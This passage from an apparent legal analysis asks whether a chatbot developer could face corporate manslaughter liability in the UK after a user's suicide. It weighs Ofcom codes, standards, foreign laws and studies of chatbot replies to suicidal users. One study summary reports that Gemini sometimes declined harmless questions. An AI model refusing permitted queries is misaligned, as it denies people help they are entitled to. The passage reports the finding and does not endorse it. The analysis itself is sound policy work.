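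The example company is more likely to dispute whether general product safety law covers a chatbot. The General Product Safety Regulations 2005 prohibit producers from supplying consumers with unsafe products. A product is safe if, in normal or foreseeable use, it presents no risk or only the minimum risk compatible with that use. The regulations would suit the example case well, because the company knew how to reduce the risk and people foreseeably talk to chatbots about suicide. But the regulations date from a time when a consumer product was normally a physical object, and a chatbot on a company's servers looks more like a service. HSE says it is working with the product regulator on a review of product safety law that includes the regulation of AI. Unless that review produces a rule for software supplied on its own, section 3 gives the prosecution a stronger argument than product safety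 law.

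## Online Safety Act codes as a benchmark

The official standards closest to the example case are the codes of practice issued by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to use these codes to recommend ways for online services to meet their legal duties, including duties about material that encourages suicide. The codes are a limited benchmark because the Act covers only some chatbots, and most of the codes' measures deal with what users post, not what a chatbot writes.

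### Which chatbots the Act covers

Parliament designed the *Online Safety Act 2023* mainly for social media and search engines. The Act covers a chatbot only if it fits one of three categories, which Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists as user-to-user services, search services and services that publish pornography. Section 3 defines a user-to-user service as one where a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A search service lets people search more than one website or database.

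| What the chatbot does | Does the Act cover the service? | Do its duties reach a private reply about suicide? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only from its own model, with no sharing and no pornography | No | No |
| Lets users share its replies with other users | Yes, as a user-to-user service | Probably not, unless someone shares the reply |
| Searches several websites or databases | Yes, as a search service | Probably, if the reply came from a search |
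| Can generate pornography | Yes | No, because the duty is to check users' ages |

The government accepts that there is a gap. In their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), two ministers described the Act's application to generative AI as "uneven".

A share button brings a chatbot within the Act, but the duties that follow mostly concern what users pass on to each other. If a suicidal user reads a reply and never shares it, no other user encounters it. Search is harder to classify. A chatbot might search the web for one answer and generate the next from its model alone, and it is unclear whether the second counts as a search result. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records a Lords speaker complaining that some companies call generative AI a search service while others say it is not one. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* reports that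 the chair of the Commons science committee said in November 2025 that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on whether the Act covered generative AI at all.

Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that this section lets ministers make regulations to bring in chatbots that the Online Safety Act leaves out, including foreign ones with links to the UK. They can do this only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from people using AI to commit or facilitate certain crimes. The power is discretionary, and the government said it would consult first. There is no public record of ministers having used it by early December 2026.

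A second new power, section 214A, lets ministers restrict children's access to online services. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 added it, as Reed Smith's *UK Government gains a faster route to regulation* explains. In its *Fact sheet* (2026), the government promises the first regulations before the end of the year, with the changes taking effect in spring 2027. In April 2026 MPs rejected a more drastic proposal, which would have made it a crime to develop a harmful chatbot, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*.

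A jury considering a death in 2026 would therefore have to ask how the chatbot worked. If the chatbot in the example case answered only from its model, the company owed the user who died no duties under the Online Safety Act.

### When the duties began

Under section 51, most of the Act's safety duties began when the first Ofcom code covering them came into force. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) gives the start dates as 17 March 2025 for the illegal content duties and 25 July 2025 for the duties to protect children from harmful content. The duty to assess each kind of risk began a day earlier.

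Encouraging or assisting serious self-harm became a "priority offence" on 8 January 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. A regulated service must take active steps to keep priority offences off its platform and remove illegal material it learns about. Encouraging or assisting suicide was already a priority offence.

Dates after the release matter too. Suppose the company had released its chatbot in February 2025 and the user had died that September. The company could not have broken the safety duties at launch, because the duties had not yet taken effect. But it ran the chatbot on its own servers and could have changed it at any time before the death. If the prosecution argued that the company left a dangerous product running, jurors could consider the duties and codes in force by September.

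Companies also had warnings before the duties began. On 8 November 2024 Ofcom published its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*, which mentioned the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. In December 2025 Ofcom wrote of reports that chatbots had encouraged people to harm or kill themselves. Even a company outside the Act would struggle to argue that nobody had thought of the danger.

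### Why the user's age matters

For adults, the Online Safety Act mainly covers illegal content, and a chatbot's encouragement of suicide may not be illegal. Under the Suicide Act 1961, a person commits an offence only if they intend to encourage or assist suicide. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a provider judging whether content is illegal must ask whether there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental element. For content from a bot, the provider considers the state of mind of whoever may be assumed to control the bot.

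This causes an odd result in the example case. The company knew about the problem and released its chatbot anyway, which could be a gross breach of duty, but it did not want the chatbot to encourage anyone's suicide, and carelessness does not amount to intent. The bad replies might therefore fall outside the illegal content duties even if the chatbot was a regulated service. The answer could be different if the chatbot had searched the web and repeated a forum post whose author wanted readers to kill themselves.

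In March 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords asked the government to remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. The speaker said chatbots might otherwise escape regulation "simply because they lack a human mens rea", or guilty mind (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). Section 216A is limited to illegal content and priority offences, so extending the Act to every chatbot would not solve this problem unless the regulations dealt with intent.

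Children have wider protection. Woodhouse's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) explains that services likely to attract children must prevent them from accessing material that promotes or encourages suicide or self-harm, without anyone having to show that the material is criminal or was meant to cause harm. Search services must instead minimise the risk that children will encounter it. Many children could be affected, since Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) finds that children are turning to chatbots for companionship.

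The example case does not give the user's age. If the user was 15 and the chatbot was a search service, the prosecution could argue that the company had broken the children's duties. If the user was 45, the prosecution might have no breach of the Act to rely on, even though the chatbot, the test results and the reply were the same. If one in ten of the 2,000 people discussing suicide plans each week were under 18, and the failure rate was the same for everyone, under-18s would receive only seven or eight of the 75 bad replies. The children's duties would not cover the rest.

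### What the codes and guidance recommend

Ofcom has separate codes for user-to-user and search services, and for illegal content and the protection of children. Some of the codes' measures would transfer easily to a chatbot's own replies, while others are designed for dangerous material that a user has posted.

| Measure in the codes | What Ofcom wrote it for | Use against a chatbot's bad replies |
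|---|---|---|
| Removing illegal posts quickly | Posts that stay online and reach more people | Little, because the user has already read the reply |
| Hash matching, which compares files with known illegal images | Uploaded pictures and videos | None, because each reply is new text |
| Keeping suicide material out of children's recommended posts | Social media feeds | Little, unless the chatbot recommends posts |
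| Showing a helpline and sources of support after a search about suicide | Large general search services | Considerable, since a chatbot can do the same |
| Checking users' ages reliably | Services that carry material harmful to children | Some, because the company can give children a more cautious version |
| Making a named senior person accountable for safety | Regulated services generally | Some, because that person can delay a release |

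The helpline measure is the closest to the example case. In Ofcom's first search codes, it applies to large services, those with more than 7 million UK users a month. The example company has 2 million a week, so it would probably fall below that threshold. The company could argue that Ofcom deliberately exempted smaller services. The prosecution could answer that adding a helpline number costs a chatbot company very little, whatever its size.

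Ofcom's guidance on risk assessment may be more useful to a jury than its codes. It sets out four steps: identify the harms to consider; assess the risk of each; decide what to do about it and record the decision; and keep the assessment under review. Both the illegal content and children's versions list suicide among the harms, and Ofcom mentions product test results as evidence a provider can use. The Act also requires a new assessment before a provider makes a significant change to its service, and releasing a new model would often count as one.

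A chatbot company could easily follow these steps, and the example company had completed part of the process by testing its model. It failed at the third step, when it had to decide what to do about a 12% failure rate. Jurors would not find an acceptable rate in Ofcom's guidance, but the prosecution could use the guidance to argue that a careful company acts on its assessment before the product reaches users.

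Ofcom also revises the codes. Osborne Clarke's *Digital regulation* (2026) reports that Ofcom had announced the addition of hash matching to the illegal content codes that spring. Lawyers at trial would need the version in force at the time of the alleged breach and could not rely on a later one written in response to the death.

### Whether the Act is health and safety legislation

The Online Safety Act would help the prosecution most if it counted as health and safety legislation under section 8 of the 2007 Act. Jurors would then have to weigh any relevant breach of the company's online safety duties, and Ofcom's codes could count as health and safety guidance because Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act.

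The wording of the *Online Safety Act 2023* gives this argument some support. Its general purpose, under section 1, is to make internet services "safer for individuals", and providers must identify and manage "risks of harm", where harm means physical or psychological harm. The Explanatory Notes to the Act describe the main obligations as "duties of care". Providers must also make a risk assessment that is "suitable and sufficient", a phrase the 1999 workplace regulations also use.

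The resemblance has a historical explanation. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, and Will Perrin drew on the 1974 Act in developing their proposal for a duty of care. Sir Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible when the government published its original plans, told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee in November 2026 that they had persuaded him to adopt a duty of care (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

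The defence could point out that the Online Safety Act also deals with fraudulent advertising, journalism and terrorism, which are not what most people mean by health and safety. Ofcom regulates communications, and Parliament gave it a separate system of investigations and fines. Section 25 of the 2007 Act does not include the Online Safety Act among its examples, though that list is not exhaustive.

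However, section 25 of the 2007 Act refers to "any statutory provision" dealing with health and safety matters, so a court could classify each duty in the Online Safety Act separately. It could count the duty to keep children away from material that encourages suicide, which aims to protect their lives, without counting the duty on fraudulent advertising, which aims to protect people's money. That reading also fits the government's view, when it drafted the 2007 Act, that food safety rules counted.

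The children's duties on suicide and self-harm therefore probably qualify. The duty to deal with illegal suicide content arguably qualifies too, though it is easier to describe as a duty about crime. There is no public record of a court deciding the question. For many chatbots the answer would make little difference, because the company is not subject to these duties and so cannot breach them.

### Using the codes as other evidence

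A prosecutor who lost that argument could still use the codes. Section 8(4) of the 2007 Act leaves jurors free to consider anything else they think relevant, and section 50 of the Online Safety Act makes Ofcom's codes admissible in legal proceedings. It also provides that a court "must take into account" a provision of a code if the provision:

- was in force at the time in question
- appears to the court to be relevant to the question it is deciding

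This is stronger than the rule for health and safety guidance, which jurors *may* consider under section 8, so calling the codes health and safety guidance would add little to their weight as evidence. The first argument helps because of what jurors must consider if the company broke the Act itself.

In a Crown Court trial, the sensible way to apply section 50 is for the judge to decide whether a provision is relevant and, if it is, direct jurors to take it into account. The jurors would then decide how much it matters. The defence might object that section 50 refers to a "court or tribunal" and not a jury, but the jury is the part of the court that decides whether a breach was gross.

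A court would exclude much of the codes as irrelevant. The measure on helplines might help jurors decide whether a company should have delayed a chatbot with a 12% failure rate, but a measure on removing users' posts would not. Section 50(3) is not limited to cases against services that the Act regulates, so a prosecutor could try to use the helpline measure against a chatbot outside the Act. The company would fairly reply that Ofcom had not addressed the recommendation to it. Jurors could still treat the measure as evidence that a cheap precaution existed and that people responsible for online safety knew about it.

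### What following or departing from a code proves

Under section 49, Ofcom must treat a provider as complying with a safety duty if the provider takes the measures a code recommends for that duty. If the example company's chatbot was a search service and the company followed every relevant measure, including the helpline measure, Ofcom could not fine it for breaching the duty those measures were meant to meet.

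That protection applies only to the duties listed in section 49, which do not include the duty of care in negligence, on which corporate manslaughter depends. Displaying a helpline number would count in the company's favour, but the chatbot might then encourage the user's plan in the same reply. The company also knew that its safeguards became much weaker in long conversations, a problem that Ofcom's code did not address.

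The company could cite *Baker*, in which employers had relied on an official noise limit, but following Ofcom's codes is much weaker evidence of reasonable care. The 1972 Code in *Baker* covered the noise that damaged the workers' hearing and gave the limit in decibels. Ofcom's codes give no limit for a chatbot's bad replies, so a company can follow them completely without having measured this danger.

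There is also some evidence that the codes could be more demanding. Woods told the Lords committee that Ofcom had focused on removing content and checking ages, both of which the Act specifically mentions. Wright said that the Act allowed more action than Ofcom was prepared to take. Woods and Wright both helped to shape the Act and have an interest in defending it, as Wright acknowledged. But the government made a similar point in its memorandum on section 216A, which said that chatbots work differently from search engines and social media and need "more tailored duties". Lauro Fava, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, also thought that covering chatbots would probably require tailored rules, though he worried about adding to legislation that was already too prescriptive.

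A company that departs from a code is not automatically at fault. Section 50(1) provides that a failure to follow a code does not "of itself" make a provider liable to legal proceedings, and section 49 allows alternative measures. A chatbot company might stop the conversation and connect a suicidal user to a trained counsellor instead of displaying a helpline number. That would depart from the recommendation but probably protect the user better.

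The 1974 Act gives HSE's approved codes of practice more force. If a defendant accused of a health and safety offence did not follow a relevant approved code, the court treats the breach as proved unless the defendant complied with the law another way. The Online Safety Act has no such rule, and the prosecution in a manslaughter trial would have to explain why each departure from a code mattered.

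If a company had departed from the codes by showing no helpline, assessing no risks and making nobody responsible for safety, jurors could infer that it had not taken the danger seriously. The example company's case is less simple because it tested its chatbot properly and then ignored the result. It might be able to show that it had followed almost everything in the codes, but the prosecution would reply that no code recommended releasing a product with a known fault that the company could fix in three weeks.

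### Ofcom's enforcement against chatbot providers

Ofcom's investigations of AI services have so far concerned sexual images and pornography. In January 2026 it opened a case against the company that provides the social network X, after reports that people were using X's chatbot, Grok, to create and share sexual images of real people without their consent, and sexual images of children. The case was still open on 14 October 2026. Ofcom had narrowed it to the illegal content duties and had not issued a provisional finding.

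The investigation also shows the Act's limits in practice. Ofcom is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risk of such images spreading on its network. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) reports that the investigation excludes xAI, the developer of Grok, and that the law limits Ofcom's ability to investigate images made by standalone chatbots. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* says Ofcom cannot investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images.

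Ofcom opened another investigation at about the same time, into Novi, which runs an AI companion service. According to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*, the investigation concerns whether Novi checked users' ages before allowing access to pornography. There is no public record of an Ofcom decision against a chatbot provider over suicide or self-harm.

Weak penalties do not explain the lack of cases. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For a company with £1 billion in such revenue, the maximum would be £100 million, five times the top of the sentencing range for corporate manslaughter.

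A chatbot company on trial might argue that Ofcom had never objected to its product. This argument would carry some weight if Ofcom had examined the test results and decided no action was necessary, but very little if the Act did not cover the chatbot, because Ofcom would have had no power to act on the results.

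## Industry frameworks, technical standards and foreign rules as a benchmark

For chatbots outside the Online Safety Act, a prosecutor could turn to documents from standards bodies, foreign governments and AI companies. None of these documents counts as health and safety guidance under section 8, but jurors could still consider them as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. However, the most detailed ones cover the prevention of disasters that harm many people, while the example case concerns one death.

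| Document | Author | Must a developer follow it? | Does it deal with the death of one user? | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | No | Only through a general assessment of effects on people | Steps for managing AI |
| AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile | The US standards institute, NIST | No | Yes, the profile lists recommendations to self-harm as a risk | Risks and suggested actions |
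| Safety chapter of the EU code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the European Commission | No, but it is one way to comply with EU law | Mainly by requiring a report afterwards | Detailed steps, though the company decides what risk is acceptable |
| Safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | The companies | Only where a law such as SB 53 requires it | No, they address mass harm | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
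| California's SB 243 | State legislature | Yes, for companion chatbots in California | Yes | A published protocol for suicidal users |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature | Yes, for developers of the most advanced models | Rarely | A published framework and incident reports |

None of them sets a maximum rate of bad replies.

### Technical standards

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001, requires an organisation to assess the risks and impact of its AI systems, decide what to do about them, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves each organisation to choose methods that suit its products. A company could therefore hold a certificate for its management system and still release a dangerous chatbot.

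A certificate would help the example company if the prosecution alleged that it had no safety system at all. But ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for documentation, which might show who read the 12% result and who decided to release the chatbot anyway. National standards bodies are adopting the standard. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2026) lists a Slovenian edition from May 2026. As more companies use the standard, a developer will find it harder to explain why it has no process for assessing risks.

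The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is similarly general. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and organisations in any sector can use it voluntarily. NIST is revising it, after the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those changes don't concern suicide, but lawyers would still need the version in force when the company made its decision.

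NIST's supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), is closer to the example case. It lists recommendations to self-harm among the technology's risks. It notes that people tell chatbots about their mental health and react badly to unhelpful replies when in distress. It also warns that restrictions on a model's output can fail when a user words a request in a new or less explicit way. After July 2024, a developer could hardly claim that this danger was unknown.

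The defence could also use the NIST supplement, which describes the science of measuring AI safety as generally immature and lets each organisation apply the framework according to its own tolerance for risk. The company might therefore argue that its test results were unreliable and that it had judged the risk tolerable. But the company found twelve times as many failures in long conversations as in short ones, and if it doubted that result, it had a reason to investigate before releasing the product. Its tolerance for risk was also not reasonable merely because it was free to choose it.

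### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance even in EU law.

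Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the code must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again. The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so jurors could not use the code to decide whether 12% was too high.

Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation concerns attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, so it does not fit the case of a suicidal user, even though the code mentions manipulation over several turns of conversation.

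The code also requires a company to look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public mental health. An appendix in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, limits these to risks that are specific to highly capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. A fault affecting thousands of suicidal users might be widespread enough, but less capable models can also encourage suicide, so the risk is probably not specific to highly capable ones.

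The code does deal with individual deaths after they happen. A company must report a death to the EU's AI Office within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The report must describe the chain of events, and the company must then analyse what caused the harmful replies. If the example company had reported an earlier suicide, the prosecution could show that the company already knew how its chatbot might contribute to another.

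Jurors could also compare the three-week delay with the code's suggestion that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most systemic risks and testing methods. The example company refused to wait about 15 business days to fix a known fault. The comparison is imperfect, because the 20 days cover a whole evaluation and not a delay after it. But the code's drafters took account of feedback from AI companies, so the figure suggests that weeks of safety work before a release are not unusual.

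Failing to meet the code would not by itself suggest a gross breach. The code often requires "state of the art" methods, which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices". A developer might fall well short of the chapter and still do as much as most careful companies. The drafters also assumed that the chapter's duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so a start-up could fairly object to being judged by the chapter as a whole.

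### Company safety frameworks

The largest developers' safety frameworks focus even less on individual users. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, OpenAI applied the framework to a new model. It decided that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity because, with the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework.

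Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also sets thresholds for capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon. Its September 2025 version added harmful manipulation, but only where the expected harm would be on a severe scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for model risk reports, outside reviews and a roadmap of safety goals, but it too is mainly about catastrophic risks. A company could follow any of these frameworks perfectly and still release a chatbot that failed suicidal users in 12% of long conversations.

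The defence might present such a framework as proof of a strong safety culture. The prosecution would answer that it dealt with different dangers, just as a factory's earthquake plan does not address the danger of an unguarded machine.

Other company documents, which describe how a chatbot should answer one person, are more relevant. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids its models to encourage or enable self-harm. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should refer people to emergency services, or give basic safety information, when someone's life is at risk. These documents suggest that leading developers agree on the aim, but neither specifies how often a model may fail.

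### American state laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is the foreign law closest to the example case. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of it on their websites.

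From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. If an operator knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243 could help to show what was practicable, although as a foreign statute it is not health and safety legislation under the 2007 Act. If the example company served California, it might already have a system for detecting suicidal users and referring them to help. Switching that system on in the UK would require a local helpline number and some testing, but would cost far less than developing it. Jurors would want a good explanation if the company had protected users in California this way but not users in the UK.

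The defence could answer that California's legislature has no authority over British companies and may have required too much. That argument would be reasonable for the reporting duties, which make little difference to a user in danger, but less convincing for crisis referrals, because Ofcom recommends something similar for large search services. If the company had a protocol that satisfied SB 243 but still failed in 12% of long conversations, compliance would help to show that the company had taken some care, and the prosecution would have to concentrate on the company's decision to ignore the test results.

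California's other law, SB 53, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must usually report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A single death can count as a critical safety incident in a few situations, such as when it results from a loss of control over a model, but a suicide encouraged by a chatbot would not normally qualify.

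New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place similar duties on large developers from January 2027. New York requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, and is the first state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Like SB 53, both laws would be weak evidence in a case about a suicide, but they could help rebut a claim that a large AI company cannot undergo outside audits or report incidents promptly.

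### The White House commitments

In September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord with the US government. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December, the signatories agreed on dates for some of this work. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

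The controls in the White House's statement are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, although "model safety" could include the safety of suicidal users. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The deadlines also fall too late for the controls to be a benchmark for a product that a company released earlier in 2026.

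The accord would be more useful against a large company that claimed it could not let outsiders examine its models. Some companies already let outsiders do this. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace and rules on conflicts of interest. A start-up could fairly object to the expense, but it could still pay a clinician to read a sample of long conversations before release.

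### What studies of chatbots show about common practice

Researchers have tested how chatbots behave in practice, which published rules for developers do not show, by posing as suicidal users or asking questions about suicide. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 questions and had 13 clinicians rate how risky it would be to answer each one directly. They then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies.

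None of the three chatbots directly answered any question in the highest risk category, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the lowest-risk questions. At the levels in between, the chatbots did not reliably distinguish between levels of risk. Gemini was much less likely than the other two to answer directly, and sometimes declined even harmless questions.

A broader study found weaker performance. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz and colleagues (2025) sent 29 chatbots, including mental health apps and general chatbots, a series of messages that suggested increasing suicide risk. None met the original criteria for an adequate response. Fifteen met a more relaxed standard, and the other fourteen were still inadequate. The chatbots commonly failed to provide emergency contact details.

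Neither of these studies tested the kind of long conversation in which the example company's safeguards failed. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, and researchers at Stanford tested such conversations in *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) by posing as teenagers while talking to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often responded well to explicit statements of distress in short exchanges, but became much less safe as conversations grew longer and the signs of distress more scattered. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

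Two months later, OpenAI published its own results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. An updated model gave compliant replies in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company estimated that its models were more than 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations.

A fair comparison of OpenAI's failure rate in long conversations with the example company's would run the same test on both products. The two companies would have used different conversations and different definitions of a bad reply, and OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases. Their separate results therefore would not show that OpenAI's failure rate was below 5% and the example company's more than twice as high.

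Researchers at the mental health company Spring Health have developed a test that could do this. In *VERA-MH* (2026), they had AI models play users with different levels of suicide risk in full conversations with chatbots. Clinicians then rated the chatbots' behaviour against a scoring guide. Their ratings largely matched one another's and those of an AI system that used the same guide. The company has a commercial interest in mental health AI, but the test is public, so an expert for either side could run it.

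An expert would need to test the products as they were when the defendant made its decision. Most of the models in the 2025 studies are now out of date, and a developer may have withdrawn the relevant version before a trial begins. If that version is unavailable, jurors might have to rely on results published around the time of the decision.

The studies show that by 2025 the best-known chatbots refused the most dangerous questions about suicide, at least when someone asked them openly in a single message. A developer whose product answered those questions would fall below a standard its main competitors already met. The chatbots' responses to ambiguous questions varied much more, and long conversations were a shared weakness.

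Common practice protects a firm only if the practice has a record of safety, and these studies had found the opposite. This weakens the argument the example company could make that its 12% failure rate was normal because its competitors shared the problem. The argument would carry more weight if those competitors had also looked for a solution and failed to find one.

### Whether a company's promises set its own standard

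Suppose the example company had publicly promised never to release a chatbot that failed in more than 5% of long conversations about suicide. The prosecution could argue that this promise set the standard, and jurors would then have a figure to compare with 12%. The 2007 Act refers to what can reasonably be expected "of the organisation", and people normally expect a company to keep its promises.

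In the Act, "expected" is better read as referring to the care that people are entitled to demand. This argument treats it as a prediction, which would mean a lower standard for a company known for carelessness, because nobody would expect it to be careful. A company cannot decide what care people are entitled to demand by its own announcement, whether it promises a great deal or very little.

The promise would still be damaging evidence. It would show that the company had thought about this danger and believed it could keep failures below 5%. Some users might have trusted the product because of it. The company would have to explain why it changed its mind. It might have discovered that the test was counting harmless replies as failures, in which case releasing the chatbot could be sensible. But if it had run out of time before the launch, the broken promise would support the prosecution's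 claim that the company put the schedule before its users' safety.

Companies do revise their promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development under certain conditions and turned some other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. It also adopted non-binding safety goals and promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and would cost about the same. Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies did the same, because otherwise it might fall behind, which would be bad for safety. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises many people had relied on.

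That dispute is about catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's reasoning would be hard to apply to the example case. Fixing the chatbot would have protected the company's own users whatever its competitors did. Waiting could have made people less safe only if they would have spent those three weeks using a more dangerous product. But if a company made a similar promise to match its competitors' suicide safeguards, the prosecution could use those competitors' methods as evidence of what the company had agreed to do.

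Holding companies to their promises could discourage them from making any. Suppose a careful developer promises to keep failures in long conversations to 0.1%, but releases a chatbot that fails in 0.5% of them. A competitor promises nothing and releases a chatbot that fails in 12%. If each chatbot has 500 long conversations about suicide in a week, the careful developer's fails two or three times and the competitor's fails 60 times. Yet only the careful developer has broken a promise, by exceeding its own limit fivefold. Lord Mance had a similar concern in *Baker* about employers that took a stricter view of noise than others did.

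The objection rules out treating a promise as the legal standard. It is weaker if jurors use the promise only as evidence, because they would still have to compare both developers with a reasonable company. The careful developer would probably not be found in gross breach, and the competitor's silence would not excuse its 60 failures. The judge could tell jurors that breaking an ambitious promise is not the same as falling far below a reasonable standard.

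Some unfairness would remain, because the careful developer has given the prosecution a document to read to the jury. SB 53 reduces this problem for catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish a framework and fining them up to $1 million per violation if they do not follow it. They cannot avoid that liability by publishing nothing, although they can word their promises cautiously. SB 243 also makes operators of companion chatbots publish their suicide protocols. A British developer that does no business in California and falls outside the Online Safety Act has no such duty, and its lawyers could reasonably advise it to publish as little as possible.

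## Internal test findings and what the firm knew

Even a developer that publishes nothing about safety has its own test results. These could matter more at trial than any outside document, because they concern the product the victim used and help show what the company knew before the death.

### What a test result can prove

A prosecutor could use a red-team finding for three purposes, each of which needs some further evidence.

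| Purpose | What the prosecution has to add | Evidence in the example case | Likely answer from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show that the risk was foreseeable | The result came before the release and reached someone who could act on it | The tests found a 12% failure rate in long conversations | The tests were unrealistic |
| To show that a precaution was available | A fix existed, would probably have worked and was affordable | Three more weeks of work would have solved the problem | The fix might have made other replies worse |
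| To show that the company tolerated the danger | People knew about the result and chose to accept it | The company kept to its launch date | Managers weighed the risk honestly and got it wrong |

An internal test finding may help to show that a danger was foreseeable without showing that managers accepted it. This would be the case if a tester reported a dangerous reply from the model the night before the launch and nobody read the message until the following week. The prosecution might instead criticise a reporting system that let the message go unread.

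The finding also has to concern the danger that caused the death. In a separate American case against OpenAI, a federal judge noted that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a defendant knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). Similarly, a test showing that a chatbot would help hackers proves very little about what its developer knew about the risk of suicide.

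### Why knowledge is not a standard

Jurors can learn the chatbot's failure rate from the 12% result, but not what rate a reasonable company would have tolerated. A company that found the same rate but had no known fix would look far less reckless than the example company, even though it knew as much about its product.

Many developers set an internal threshold that a model must meet before release. If the example company had set its threshold at 5%, that would show its own staff thought 12% was too high. The threshold would not make 5% the legal standard, for the same reason that a public promise does not. A threshold of 15% would not make the release acceptable either.

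What the company knew matters most once jurors have decided that a reasonable company would have waited to release the product. Releasing it without realising the danger is a mistake, perhaps a bad one, but a company falls further below the standard if it knew about the danger and could easily have removed it.

### The death of Alice Figueiredo

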